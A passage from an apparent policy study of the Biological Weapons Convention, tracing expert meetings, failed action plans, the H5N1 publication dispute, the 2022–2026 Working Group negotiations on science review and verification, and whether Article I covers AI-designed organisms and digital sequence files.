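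### The expert meetings of 2018 to 2020

Members had a chance to repair the damage at their yearly meeting at the end of 2017. In November Russia, Britain and the United States, which agreed on very little at the time, said jointly that it was "vital to redouble efforts" to find a new programme. In December members agreed to continue the expert meetings, which many countries had not expected, according to the Arms Control Association.

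The new programme had five expert meetings each year, including a two-day meeting on science and technology, which gave the subject more time than before. In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden used this meeting to propose an advisory forum of scientific and technical experts. But the programme's results needed consensus, which had also been a weakness of earlier programmes. Late payments by member states forced the organisers to shorten the 2018 meeting of states parties, and the pandemic delayed the 2020 round until 2021. Despite extensive discussion, members agreed on no substantive result from any of the three rounds.

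A survey of governments by the UN's disarmament research institute found that by then few opposed a science review mechanism in principle, but that they disagreed about its purpose and form. Revill and colleagues list the open questions as what the mechanism would be for, what it would produce and who would take part.

It is hard to decide who should take part in a science review. A panel of twenty specialists could read the technical literature and write a useful report, but most of the 183 members would have no one on it. Governments that already suspect wealthy countries of using security as an excuse to restrict trade in biotechnology would have little reason to trust its findings. A forum open to every member avoids that problem, but many delegations have no scientist, so the same few countries could dominate the discussion, or it could turn into another diplomatic debate. Some proposals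 tried to keep politics out altogether. Spain's 2016 paper called for a "politically independent" process, which may not appeal to governments that want a say in the conclusions.

Since 2011, governments have objected to proposals for science review because of the cost, the membership of a panel or the absence of binding negotiations. None of these objections depended on the scope of Article I. The strong form of the substitution view requires at least one government to have said that the ban's broad coverage made a review unnecessary, and no account of these meetings reports this. The weak form has slightly more support, because each conference that restated the scope could report that it had taken science into account in some sense, although it had not examined the science. But people close to the treaty knew that restating the scope was not a review, so they wrote one proposal after another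 for one.

### A treaty that does not mention research

Research oversight was harder to fit into the Convention because the Convention does not list research among the activities it bans. The risk from peaceful research is that someone else might misuse the results or that an accident might happen. Restating the scope of the ban, even in broad terms, does not help a government decide whether such research should go ahead.

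Sims thought regulation of research "must surely come one day" if biological disarmament was to be secure. He wanted a separate set of research rules alongside the Convention. He did not expect the Convention to provide them, partly because universities, drug companies and biotechnology firms would have a stake in them. The rules would set the limit on permitted work well short of weapons development, so that a programme heading towards a weapon would break them before it broke the Convention.

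The annual meetings returned to the subject in 2003, when they discussed how countries keep dangerous microbes secure, in 2005, when they discussed codes of conduct for scientists, and in 2008, when they discussed oversight and education. The 2006 Final Declaration addressed the responsibilities of scientists and encouraged people to report suspicious work, and Sims credits the 2005 talks with influencing those paragraphs. The meetings and the declaration left the decisions to national governments, many of which had no laws to put the Convention into effect.

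### The action plan that failed in 2006

The most practical attempt to deal with missing national laws was an action plan on national implementation. It had a successful model in the chemical weapons treaty, whose members ran a plan from 2003 to 2005 to help one another pass laws and set up national authorities, which the OPCW then followed up. The BWC plan would have let the new support unit give governments systematic help with legislation, regulation and enforcement. It would not have created international oversight of research, but it would have provided part of the foundation, because a government can hardly supervise risky research without legal power over the laboratories.

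An action plan on national laws to implement the convention looked likely to pass until the last week of the 2006 conference. Non-aligned countries then pressed for more attention to Article X, which promises peaceful cooperation in biology. A separate action plan on that article had already been proposed, and Masood Khan, the conference president, tried to satisfy both sides by merging the two into one plan on "comprehensive implementation". The United States wanted the merged plan to emphasise national laws, while Iran wanted it to emphasise cooperation. No draft satisfied both countries, and the conference dropped the plan.

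The merger was well meant, but it meant that a dispute over one subject caused the other to fail. Relations between the two countries were already bad because of Iran's nuclear programme, and they had clashed over the protocol at the preparatory meeting in April. Their dispute was unrelated to Article I.

Guthrie thought that losing the plan "may be no great loss". He argued that a plan achieves only as much as governments put into it, and that a significant number of them seemed determined to do much of the work anyway. The Final Declaration's section on Article IV also included many of the plan's features, with stronger wording on criminal laws than before.

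Here an agreed statement took over some of the content of a failed measure, much as the 1980 text on consultations had done with Sweden's amendment, and helped to preserve ideas that would otherwise have disappeared. But an instruction to pass laws is of limited use to a small country that doesn't know how to draft them, and the governments with the fewest lawyers and officials most needed the plan. Sims called its failure the main disappointment of the conference. The European Union continued to offer legal help to individual countries under its own programme, which reached some of these governments.

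### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over research oversight in this period began in 2011. Two groups of scientists, one in Rotterdam and the other in Madison, Wisconsin, had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous virus early. Critics feared that the virus might be released by accident or that somebody might use the published details to cause harm.

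The American government had paid for much of the research, so it asked its biosecurity advisory board to review the papers. On 20 December 2011 it announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. The BWC's Seventh Review Conference, which closed in Geneva two days later, reaffirmed that Article I applied to all developments in the life sciences, but it had no means of advising on the two papers.

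Other institutions dealt with the problem. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they extended to about a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly flu specialists, which favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The American board then considered revised versions and in March voted unanimously to support publishing the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the key parts of the Dutch one. Both appeared by the end of June.

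Governments also used their own laws and funding rules. The Dutch authorities told the Rotterdam group that it needed an export licence to send its paper to an American journal. The group's leader applied under protest and received one in April. In March the United States introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on fifteen dangerous agents and toxins. In 2014 it paused new funding for certain studies of flu and two coronavirus diseases, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of such proposals.

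The argument was about whether peaceful work was worth the risk and how much of it to publish. Nobody seriously suggested that the scientists were making weapons, so the breadth of Article I was hardly relevant, and a narrower or more detailed ban would not have settled the argument either. Members could have adopted separate rules for research, as Sims had hoped, but they had none ready. The standing agenda item on science that they created that month only allowed them to discuss the issue.

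The episode offers some support for relying on national oversight. Officials, scientists and editors took the risk seriously and changed the rules afterwards. But the review began only after the scientists had finished the experiments and written up the results, and the response depended on where the laboratories were. The Netherlands and the United States had working export controls, expert advisers and research funders with the power to set conditions. If the same work had taken place in a country with no relevant laws and no foreign funding, the journals might have been the only check on it. The 2006 action plan would have been aimed at such countries, though it's impossible to say how many would have used it.

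### The Tianjin guidelines

Codes of conduct for scientists progressed more slowly, mostly outside the treaty's formal decisions. China and other governments supported them at the 2016 conference, where China and Pakistan proposed a model code that members could adapt. After the conference failed to agree on a programme, researchers at Tianjin University developed the code with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and the network of science academies that had helped with the 2011 background paper. They published the result in 2021 as the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*.

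The guidelines set out ten principles, including obeying the law, considering risks throughout a project, training students and taking care when publishing results that someone could misuse. They are advice to scientists and institutions writing their own codes. No government has to adopt them, and a laboratory that ignores them faces no penalty unless its employer, its funder or national law imposes one.

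Voluntary guidelines have some advantages. They can address companies and individual researchers, whom the Convention does not bind directly, and work can start without the agreement of 183 governments. Chinese and American institutions could also work on them together while their governments disagreed on most other issues. However, CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) reports that delegates removed an endorsement of the guidelines from that conference's final text, despite broad support for it. The endorsement would not have made the guidelines binding, and no reported objection relied on the scope of Article I.

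### What the talks achieved

Defenders of the annual meetings would say that most of their value lay outside formal decisions, as Guthrie argues for the first round, from 2003 to 2005. The meetings concentrated on practical subjects and made the discussion less bitter. They also gave governments a reason to keep people in post who understood biological weapons and who might otherwise have moved to other jobs after the protocol collapsed. India, which had doubted the process, told the 2006 conference that experience had changed its mind. This is fairly good evidence, since India had no obvious reason to flatter a programme that other countries had designed.

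Some of the talks also led to specific proposals. After the 2012–2015 round, the BWPP thought the most productive subject had been Article VII, under which members help a country endangered by biological weapons. Governments had moved on to practical questions such as how to request help and whether to build a database of available assistance. The meetings also helped produce the many detailed designs for a science review that governments submitted in 2016 and 2019, whereas in 2006 members had been arguing about whether science should be on the agenda at all.

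It is harder to show that the talks improved national practice. Before each review conference, members can report on how they are complying with the treaty. Twenty governments did so in 2006, 36 in 2011 and, after four more years of meetings, 29 of 177 in 2016. These reports are a crude measure of national practice, because a government can improve its laboratories without reporting it, but the figures don't show a steady rise in openness among members.

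Delegations also lose knowledge gained in meetings. Revill and colleagues note that national officials often change jobs, and that some delegates cover many disarmament subjects alone. An ambassador who learned about DNA synthesis in 2012 had probably left Geneva by 2016. A permanent scientific body would have kept records and could have built on them. Without one, many participants in each new round of talks had to start from the beginning.

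## The 2022 conference and the Working Group that followed

The Ninth Review Conference, in December 2022, reversed the usual pattern. At most earlier conferences, members agreed on what the ban covers but not on measures that would cost much money or open their laboratories to inspection. This time they could not agree on a Final Declaration, so they did not reaffirm the scope of Article I. But they put verification back on their agenda after 21 years and promised a mechanism for reviewing science.

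### How members lost the declaration

The conference ran from 28 November to 16 December, with 137 delegations taking part. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), a committee of all members spent eleven meetings reviewing the Convention article by article and produced a compilation of proposals on which it could not agree. At the last plenary meeting, delegates did not adopt the draft declaration, but they did adopt the other part of the usual outcome, the decisions and recommendations for the following years.

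The official record names no objector, but observers generally blame Russia. After invading Ukraine that February, Russia had accused the United States of illegal military work in Ukrainian biological laboratories. It called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, the first since Cuba's 1997 complaint about crop pests, and then took its case to the Security Council, which in early November rejected its call for an investigation. At the conference itself, Russia left the Eastern European Group, one of the three regional groups that share out posts, and formed a new group of which it was the only member.

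A declaration on every article would have had to cover the consultation and complaint procedures that Russia had just used, and no account of that year's events was likely to satisfy both Russia and the United States. A list of decisions about meetings and staff could avoid the subject. Because members adopt the declaration as a whole, the statement on scope would have been lost with the rest even if every delegation had supported it.

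### What members agreed to do

The conference's main decision was to create a Working Group, open to all members, that would develop measures to strengthen the Convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". Members gave it seven topics: peaceful cooperation under Article X, science, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries under attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances.

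They also made two more specific promises, "to develop with a view to establishing" one mechanism that would assess new science and advise governments, and another that would support peaceful cooperation. The wording meant that neither mechanism existed yet and that both would have to wait for the Working Group's recommendations.

The group could work only by consensus. It had fifteen working days a year from 2023 to 2026, and members urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. They also specified that it did not replace the Ad Hoc Group, whose 1994 mandate to negotiate a protocol has never formally ended. Governments that still wanted a protocol could therefore join the new group without giving up that mandate.

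### What this does to the two views

At first sight, the 2022 conference looks like good evidence for the strong form of the substitution view, which holds that reaffirming the convention's scope reduces the pressure for action. Members adopted no declaration and took more action than they had in two decades.

But the order of events makes it unlikely that the Working Group was a substitute for the draft declaration. Delegates were still considering the draft on the last day, long after a facilitator had begun work on the future programme. The idea for the group also predated the conference. CBW Events traces a significant change back to an American proposal for a working group, which Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins presented to an annual meeting in 2021. Canada and the Netherlands brought their own plan for an expert group to the conference, with more than twenty co-sponsors.

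The 2001–2002 conference also ended without a declaration and produced little more than a programme of annual meetings. The obvious difference is that the United States wanted to end the talks on a binding agreement in 2001, whereas in 2022 it wanted a new group. Whether a conference had reaffirmed the scope of Article I made no visible difference in either year.

In 2022, members found it harder to agree on the declaration than on the measure, partly because the measure was a mandate for further talks and did not commit them to any inspections. This also qualifies the expectation that, under the consensus rule, easy declarations will pass and demanding measures will fail.

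For the adaptation view, the conference exposed a weakness in how the treaty is updated. If each update depends on a new consensus every five years, a dispute about Ukrainian laboratories can stop members from settling an unrelated question about biology. No such question seems to have been urgent in 2022, so the lack of a declaration did little damage. But the latest reaffirmation dates from 2016 and will be eleven years old by the conference due in 2027, a longer gap than the one between 1996 and 2006.

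### Whether the scope has narrowed

A government would have a weak case for claiming that the ban shrank in 2022 when members failed to repeat their earlier understandings. Nobody revoked those understandings, and Article I did not change. Members also told the Working Group to take into account, as appropriate, "all documents agreed by the States Parties under the Convention", which include the earlier Final Declarations. They thereby treated the old texts as still relevant, though they stopped short of the endorsement that the United States refused in 2006.

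The later talks also proceeded as if the scope were intact. CBW Events' reports from the 2026 sessions describe no disagreement about whether the ban covers a new technology. In August the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned of a gap in understanding and governance of viruses designed with AI, but he did not suggest that Article I might not cover them.

Guthrie wrote in a background note for the February session, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), that the general purpose criterion keeps the ban relevant whatever science produces, including undiscovered pathogens. He added that diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly. Their silence about scope could therefore mean that they agree on it or that they were arguing about other things.

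### From half the text to 93.5 per cent

The Working Group did not meet its target of finishing in 2025. By August it had a "rolling text" based on the work of diplomats the chair had asked to lead on each topic. In October Meyer circulated the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for adoption at the seventh session, from 8 to 12 December. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), delegates had reached page 21 of 29 and agreed on about half the text when the session closed. They adopted a procedural report that recorded little more than that they had met.

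Members then moved one of the two weeks planned for August 2026 to February, to keep up momentum. By this time delegates were working from a draft that marked text agreed in a formal meeting in green and text agreed informally in yellow. The rest had no colour, and square brackets enclosed wording that some delegations had proposed and others had not accepted. About 60 per cent of the text was green or yellow when the February session began, and 75 per cent when it ended. By the end of the August session the secretariat put the figure at 93.5 per cent.

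These percentages exaggerate how close members were. They measure the amount of text, so a long paragraph about a website can count for more than the two words "by consensus", which could decide whether a new body functions at all. Meyer said in February that the remaining quarter "may be the most difficult parts". Even the green text is provisional, because governments accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report. If they don't, none of them has to stand by what it agreed.

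Yellow text was even less secure. In August Meyer expected to turn it green quickly, but on the first morning a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others objected to later ones. He asked why governments sent people to informal talks if they were going to reopen the results, and ended the day early, telling delegates to go home and "think about if they want to be serious". The next day went better. He then divided the hardest subjects among small private groups, but some delegations had only one person available and could not follow them all.

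### How the science mechanism would work

The draft combines a small expert panel with a forum open to every member, the two designs that had divided governments in the previous round of talks.

The larger body, the Review Group, would bring together experts from member states, and a government without an expert at a meeting could send an observer. The smaller one, the Reporting Committee, would have up to 25 members, nominated by governments but serving as individuals rather than as their representatives. In February delegations increasingly supported a plan under which the mechanism's chair, in consultation with members, would choose a balanced list from the nominations, and the review conference would approve it as a package. Many delegations also wanted the committee's members to come from the Review Group.

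The review conference would set "broad themes" for the work every five years. Temporary working groups, each created for a specific time, could handle narrower or unexpected subjects. These groups would normally need sixty days' notice to meet, but their members could agree to meet sooner. All members would share the cost of the Reporting Committee, while a temporary group could also use voluntary contributions.

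Governments disagreed until August about how often the mechanism should report. Some wanted annual reports, while others wanted only the review conference to consider reports. According to CBW Events, a small group led by Pakistan found a solution in which the Review Group would report to members every year and the review conference would also receive a compilation covering all five years.

Mirror biology is a convenient test of the design. Scientists are discussing whether someone might one day build organisms from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Article I already covers such an organism if a state makes it as a weapon, but members lack a way to find out how feasible it is, what harm it could do and which research brings it closer. At present they depend on volunteers to hold briefings during lunch breaks. UNODA lists a briefing on mirror biology for delegates in August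 2026, organised by Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, at which the speakers planned to discuss how a future science mechanism could track the subject. Under the draft, members could choose mirror biology as a theme in 2027 or ask a temporary group to study it, and they would hear about it every year.

Several details could still undermine this. Some delegations want only a review conference to have the power to create temporary groups, which could mean waiting up to five years, while others would also let the annual meeting create them. The February draft also had a faster route, in which the mechanism's chair proposes a group in writing and it goes ahead unless any member objects. A government could therefore use this route to block a line of inquiry it disliked without explaining itself at a meeting.

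Delegates have also argued about the experts' independence. Experts would have to declare conflicts of interest, but the draft had no penalty for a false declaration, and some delegations feared the requirement would be ineffective. Guthrie, who has made such declarations as an adviser, replied that experts take them seriously because a false one can damage their reputation and future funding. That is probably true of many academics, but it is less reassuring when a scientist's career depends on a government ministry.

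Timing is also a problem, because the chair has to compile the list of experts before the review conference can approve it, but the mechanism cannot have a chair until the conference establishes it. Guthrie thought members would need a one-off arrangement to get the mechanism started. Delegates have also disagreed on whether the mechanism should continue until a conference ends it or expire unless each conference renews it. The second option would leave it as insecure as the treaty's support unit.

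Many of the people settling these questions in February had no direct experience of science advice. Various organisations had taught diplomats how science advisory bodies work before the 2022 conference, but Guthrie estimated that perhaps a handful of those diplomats were still taking part three years later.

### The plan for more talks on verification

The draft would have the 2027 conference create another open-ended working group to discuss compliance and verification, but it does not set up verification itself. By February there was clear agreement on creating the group, and the dispute has been about what it may discuss.

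Part of the disagreement concerns the words "possible legally-binding measures", which Meyer had copied from the 2022 decision. Some delegations objected to "possible", as they had in 2022, arguing that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others answered that a binding core could work alongside voluntary measures, so the group should be free to consider both. In August the United States also raised questions about the term "legally-binding". A Dutch facilitator who consulted delegations in February had concluded that the phrase was still the best basis for agreement, presumably because it did not commit the group to either position.

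Delegations also disagreed about which promises to verify. In February the United States proposed concentrating on Articles I and II, the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted verification to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which would include Article X and so allow members to examine whether rich countries were sharing biotechnology. Others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as Article III, which forbids members to help anyone else acquire biological weapons.

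The American position is easier to turn into a procedure. An inspector can ask why a plant has a machine for milling dried bacteria, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that a country has cooperated enough. Still, a government that gets little from the treaty except the promise of cooperation has a reason to resist a system that checks only the other promises.

In August the facilitator proposed new wording that drew on Article I, which sets out what the treaty prohibits, and delegates agreed on almost all the remaining points about what the group might discuss. The substitution view predicts that governments will use the breadth of the ban as a reason to avoid verification, but here they used the text of the ban to get past an obstacle to discussing verification. This is only weak evidence against that view, since they were just settling an agenda.

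Inspections would also still be many years away. If the 2027 conference creates the group, it will need time to work and will probably have to report to a later conference, the next of which is due in 2032. Members would then have to negotiate and ratify a binding agreement. In the 1990s they spent two years studying verification measures and more than six negotiating, without reaching an agreement. Meyer was worried about such delays in August, when he told delegates that they should find ways for the 2027 conference to carry out parts of the report immediately, without starting processes that could produce nothing until 2032.

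### Consensus and the annual meeting

At the start of the August session, Meyer set aside two subjects, the role of consensus in the new bodies and the power of the annual meeting of member states, so that they would not hold up everything else.

Governments that insist on consensus argue that international cooperation depends on it, and that a country that joined the treaty in the 1970s did not agree to let a majority give it new duties. Critics reply that in practice the rule gives every government a veto, and the Convention's history largely supports them. The dispute is sharper over science, because governments' approval has no bearing on whether a finding about a virus is true. Several delegations that wanted the experts to report by consensus accepted in February that a report could set out the experts' differing views. That would prevent anyone from vetoing a report altogether, though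 it might make the report vague.

The annual meeting is the only regular occasion between review conferences when members could decide anything. Some governments want it to take administrative and substantive decisions, such as filling a post or starting a study. Others want to keep those powers with the review conference, presumably because they worry that an annual meeting, which many small delegations barely follow, could commit them to things they would have resisted at a review conference.

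The case for giving the annual meeting more power is strong because review conferences have often failed. If the 2027 conference could not agree on the members of the Reporting Committee, the mechanism might do nothing for five years unless the annual meeting could decide instead. When members failed to agree on a work programme in 2016, they passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which succeeded. But the annual meeting also works by consensus, and Russia's objections about observers have kept recent ones to a minimum. Giving it more power would let members try to agree every year, but it would not make any government easier to persuade.

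### Sanctions, exports and money

In August, Meyer also put aside the subject of "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for economic and trade sanctions. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment. Exporting countries want to keep the right to decide whether a sale might help someone make weapons. Each side can find support in Articles III and X. Guthrie thought this was probably the hardest issue, and could not remember any text on it that had pleased everyone.

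India and Norway led the small group on sanctions. India proposed language taken largely from earlier review conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention, reasoning that governments would find it hard to reject words they had already accepted. This partly worked. By the end of the week, delegates had reworded a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers to recall the understandings of earlier conferences, and had agreed on all but one of its two sub-paragraphs. Additional understandings were therefore useful in 2026 on a subject unrelated to new science, because members could reuse their wording when they could not agree on anything new.

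Members also disagreed about who could pay into the proposed fund for the cooperation mechanism. India reminded them that they had first discussed compulsory contributions and had later made them voluntary to win agreement. The United States objected to accepting money from donors that are not member states. This would exclude the European Union, which pays for much of the existing practical work. Everyone else who spoke on this in the plenary wanted a wider pool of donors, and the Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute alone if the Union could not. Guthrie found the American reasons unclear and thought they might reflect a change of policy.

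The fund could also affect the science mechanism, because many governments see the two mechanisms as a pair. Delegates have reordered paragraphs to make the two texts match. A dispute over one could block both, as happened with the merged action plan in 2006. But the pairing also gives developing countries that care little about science review a reason to support the package.

### Who is holding up the report

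Guthrie wrote in February that "just a few delegations" were delaying the work, and in August named Iran and Russia as the two that had recently objected to its general direction. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries promised to cooperate more closely in international forums, and mentioned the BWC specifically.

Russia's positions are fairly consistent. It wants to separate cooperation under Article X from emergency help under Article VII, while most members think the two support each other. It objects to observers speaking at meetings. It pressed members to consider its proposal that governments declare the military biological laboratories they run abroad, which continues its campaign against American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. In February it called the discussion a "first reading" of a draft that members had been negotiating for months, and Meyer firmly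 rejected that description.

CBW Events describes Iran's specific objections in less detail. In August, Iran wanted delegates to turn to the uncoloured text and submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. In 2016 it blocked a programme of talks because it wanted negotiations on compliance, so it may see the proposed verification group as more talks instead of negotiations. This is a guess, however, and Iran has agreed to most of the draft.

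The daily reports show that the United States was often the obstacle too. In August it was the only delegation that would not join a consensus on the geographical and gender balance of the science experts, having earlier tried to remove any reference to either. It was also alone in the plenary on the question of outside donors. These objections were narrower than Russia's, but one government's objection is enough to stop a consensus. The confidence-building section was still finished in August, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to consider it. Meyer found it funny that the two countries could agree.

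India has mostly acted as a broker, although it wants any verification arrangements to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". The other delegations that CBW Events describes do not divide neatly into two groups. Niger, for example, wanted the text to guarantee fair geographical representation of experts rather than just aim for it, and France and Sweden started from different positions on how to run the cooperation mechanism.

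### The argument over the Tianjin guidelines

The smallest dispute of 2026 was about how to mention the Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct for scientists. The United States had supported endorsing them in 2022. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the United States could not accept endorsing them unless the text also mentioned other guidelines.

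The draft had once endorsed the guidelines, but in August 2026 it only "acknowledged" them. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran suggested that members "take note" of the guidelines instead. China pointed out that the text had once said "endorse" and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

None of these verbs would oblige a laboratory to do anything. The American point about other guidelines was reasonable, since the World Health Organization and several governments have published their own, and members could have addressed it by adding a few titles. The dispute was probably more about credit for a text named after a Chinese city. The dispute suggests that binding rules on research have little prospect in this forum, but it was not about the scope of Article I. No government opposed the guidelines by arguing that the ban already dealt with the problem.

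### Bencini's warning and the last session

Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, spoke on the final day of the August session, which was also his last working day in Geneva. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes him praising the "huge progress" on the two mechanisms, which he called a first step towards the institutions that the Convention lacks. He said he was optimistic about December, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said members would then be back where they were in 2021, before the conference that created the Working Group, because he did not expect them to repeat what they had done since.

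Bencini had an interest in saying this, since the group was his conference's main achievement and a frightening deadline can help negotiators. There are still good reasons to take him seriously. The text agreed so far would lose even its provisional standing, and the diplomats who know the draft would move on. Guthrie doubted that many governments would pay for four more years of talks after an expensive failure. However, a later conference could reuse the wording, as members reused old language on transfers in August. The collapse of the protocol in 2001 also did not prevent a new start in 2022, although that took 21 years.

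Some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggested that the obvious candidate was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It could support investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice for those investigations. Because it has no equivalent of the BWC's Article X, nobody would have to balance a science mechanism against one for cooperation. But the Protocol does not cover most of what the BWC prohibits, including building and storing biological weapons.

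The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026 with five working days left. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates by video that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he urged them to agree on the report that week, so that the 2027 conference could act on it without delay, and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. Blick's *L'IA facilite le développement des armes biologiques, avertit l'ONU* (2026) reports that governments were trying to return to verification about twenty years after the United States had begun blocking it.

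This is the Working Group's last scheduled session. Member states then hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December, where they have to set the dates of the next review conference. Even if the group adopts its report, that conference will still have to approve the mechanisms and the verification talks by consensus, so any government that gives way in December can still object in 2027.

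## What Article I covers when biology is designed with AI

Members have agreed since 1986 that Article I covers artificially created organisms, so it covers a virus designed with AI once somebody has built it. Members are less familiar with the design itself, because it exists as a computer file before anyone builds the virus. Article I bans agents, toxins, weapons and equipment, and does not mention information.

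### What AI can do in biology

Two kinds of AI system matter here. Biological design tools are models trained on DNA or protein sequences that scientists use to generate new sequences. Chatbots are general models, trained mostly on text, that can explain a method, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. The two are starting to merge, since a chatbot can now operate a design tool as part of a longer task.

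In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using an AI design tool to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the team started from. The tool's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

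Protein design is further along. According to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review backed by about thirty governments, AI systems can design proteins that bind to human targets far more effectively than natural ones do. Drug companies want such proteins, but many toxins are also proteins. By then, AI systems were also automating parts of laboratory research, which reduces the expertise needed for complex work.

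It is harder to measure how much AI helps someone with no training. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical questions in virology. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 44 per cent. A month later Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give people with basic scientific training real help in making biological weapons.

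A model that answers questions well may still be of little help in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks and let half of them use AI models, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial, so its result may understate how much AI could help people now. The October 2025 update called the evidence on weapons "limited and contested".

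### An organism designed as a weapon

The easiest case for Article I is a government using an AI design tool to produce a new virus that will make enemy soldiers ill. The virus is a biological agent with no peaceful justification, so Article I covers it even though software chose the sequence.

*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the legal argument that Article I covers a closely related technology, DNA and RNA that a machine makes from a digital sequence. The argument rests partly on the phrase "whatever their origin or method of production", which on a strict reading applies only to toxins, but it has three other grounds. The preamble states the aim of excluding "completely" the possibility that anyone will use biological agents as weapons. General terms such as "biological agents" support a reading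 that keeps up with technology. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the law on the use of force applies to all weapons, whatever technology they use. These arguments and the 2006 sentence on scope apply equally to a virus designed with AI.

The government would breach Article I well before an attack, because the article forbids development. Under Article III, it could not give the virus to anyone or help another state make it. Article IV would require the government to stop companies and individuals on its territory from doing the same work.

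These duties bind 190 member states, including Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The Convention does not directly bind companies or private persons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states, including those outside the treaty, to have and enforce laws that forbid private groups and individuals from making, acquiring or using biological weapons.

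### The same organism made for medicine

Article I permits a hospital to make an identical virus to treat patients. The treaty has to work this way because doctors already use viruses similar to those from California against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Article III allows a company to sell its virus to a clinic abroad, provided the company is not helping a weapons programme, and Article X encourages such trade. Article IV requires governments to prevent weapons work, so they may need to monitor laboratories that make these viruses, but they do not have to close them.

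AI makes purpose harder to judge. When a laboratory holds anthrax, outsiders know what the bacterium does and roughly how much of it a vaccine project needs. Nobody has such experience with a newly designed organism, so outsiders have to rely more on the owner's explanation.

Defensive research gives lawyers the most to argue about, because Article I allows agents for "protective" purposes. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, point out that the tools for defending against an imagined AI-designed pathogen could also create it. A defence ministry might design a virus that defeats existing vaccines and say, perhaps truthfully, that it needs the virus to test a better vaccine.

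Governments had a version of this argument before AI. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax to test its vaccine. American officials called all of this work defensive. The anthrax strain fell under the first paragraph of Article I, which has an exception for protective work. The bomb fell under the second paragraph, which has no such exception; the only test is whether the device was designed for hostile use. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether building the bomb was legal.

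INSS raises the same problem for modern biotechnology, asking when work with a powerful general technique stops being peaceful research and becomes preparation for weapons. More precise wording would not settle this, because it would not show what the defence ministry intends to do with its virus.

### A design that nobody has built

If the virus exists only as a file containing its genetic sequence, the file is not a "microbial or other biological agent", since it cannot infect anyone. The members also understand the ban to extend to the "components" of agents. That can reasonably cover a piece of DNA, which is a physical part of a virus, but it is harder to apply to a text file that describes the DNA.

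The word "develop" is a better basis for applying Article I to designs. The article forbids states to develop agents as well as to produce them, and the word would add little if development began only once someone was growing the agent. An engineer who draws up plans for a missile is already developing it. On this reading, a defence ministry that commissions a viral design for use as a weapon has broken the treaty, even if it never builds the virus.

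A government could argue that generating designs is only research, which Article I does not mention. The Californian results give this argument some support, because roughly 95 per cent of the designs failed, and a design that will probably not work looks more like a hypothesis than a prototype. But missile designs often fail too, and the strength of the argument depends on whether the government has started working towards a weapon. If it has, the argument is unconvincing. The argument is much stronger if the government's scientists were exploring what such tools can do and nobody had planned a weapon.

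A more serious gap arises if a government ends its weapons programme but keeps the files. Article I bans retaining agents, and Article II requires members to destroy or convert "agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery". Neither mentions records. South Africa, for example, kept technical records of its apartheid-era programme on computer discs after closing it in the 1990s. Companies now routinely make DNA to order from a digital sequence, so keeping a design is closer to keeping a small stock of the agent than it was thirty years ago. A lawyer could argue that a government that keeps weapon designs is still developing weapons, but this is hard to sustain if nobody uses the files.

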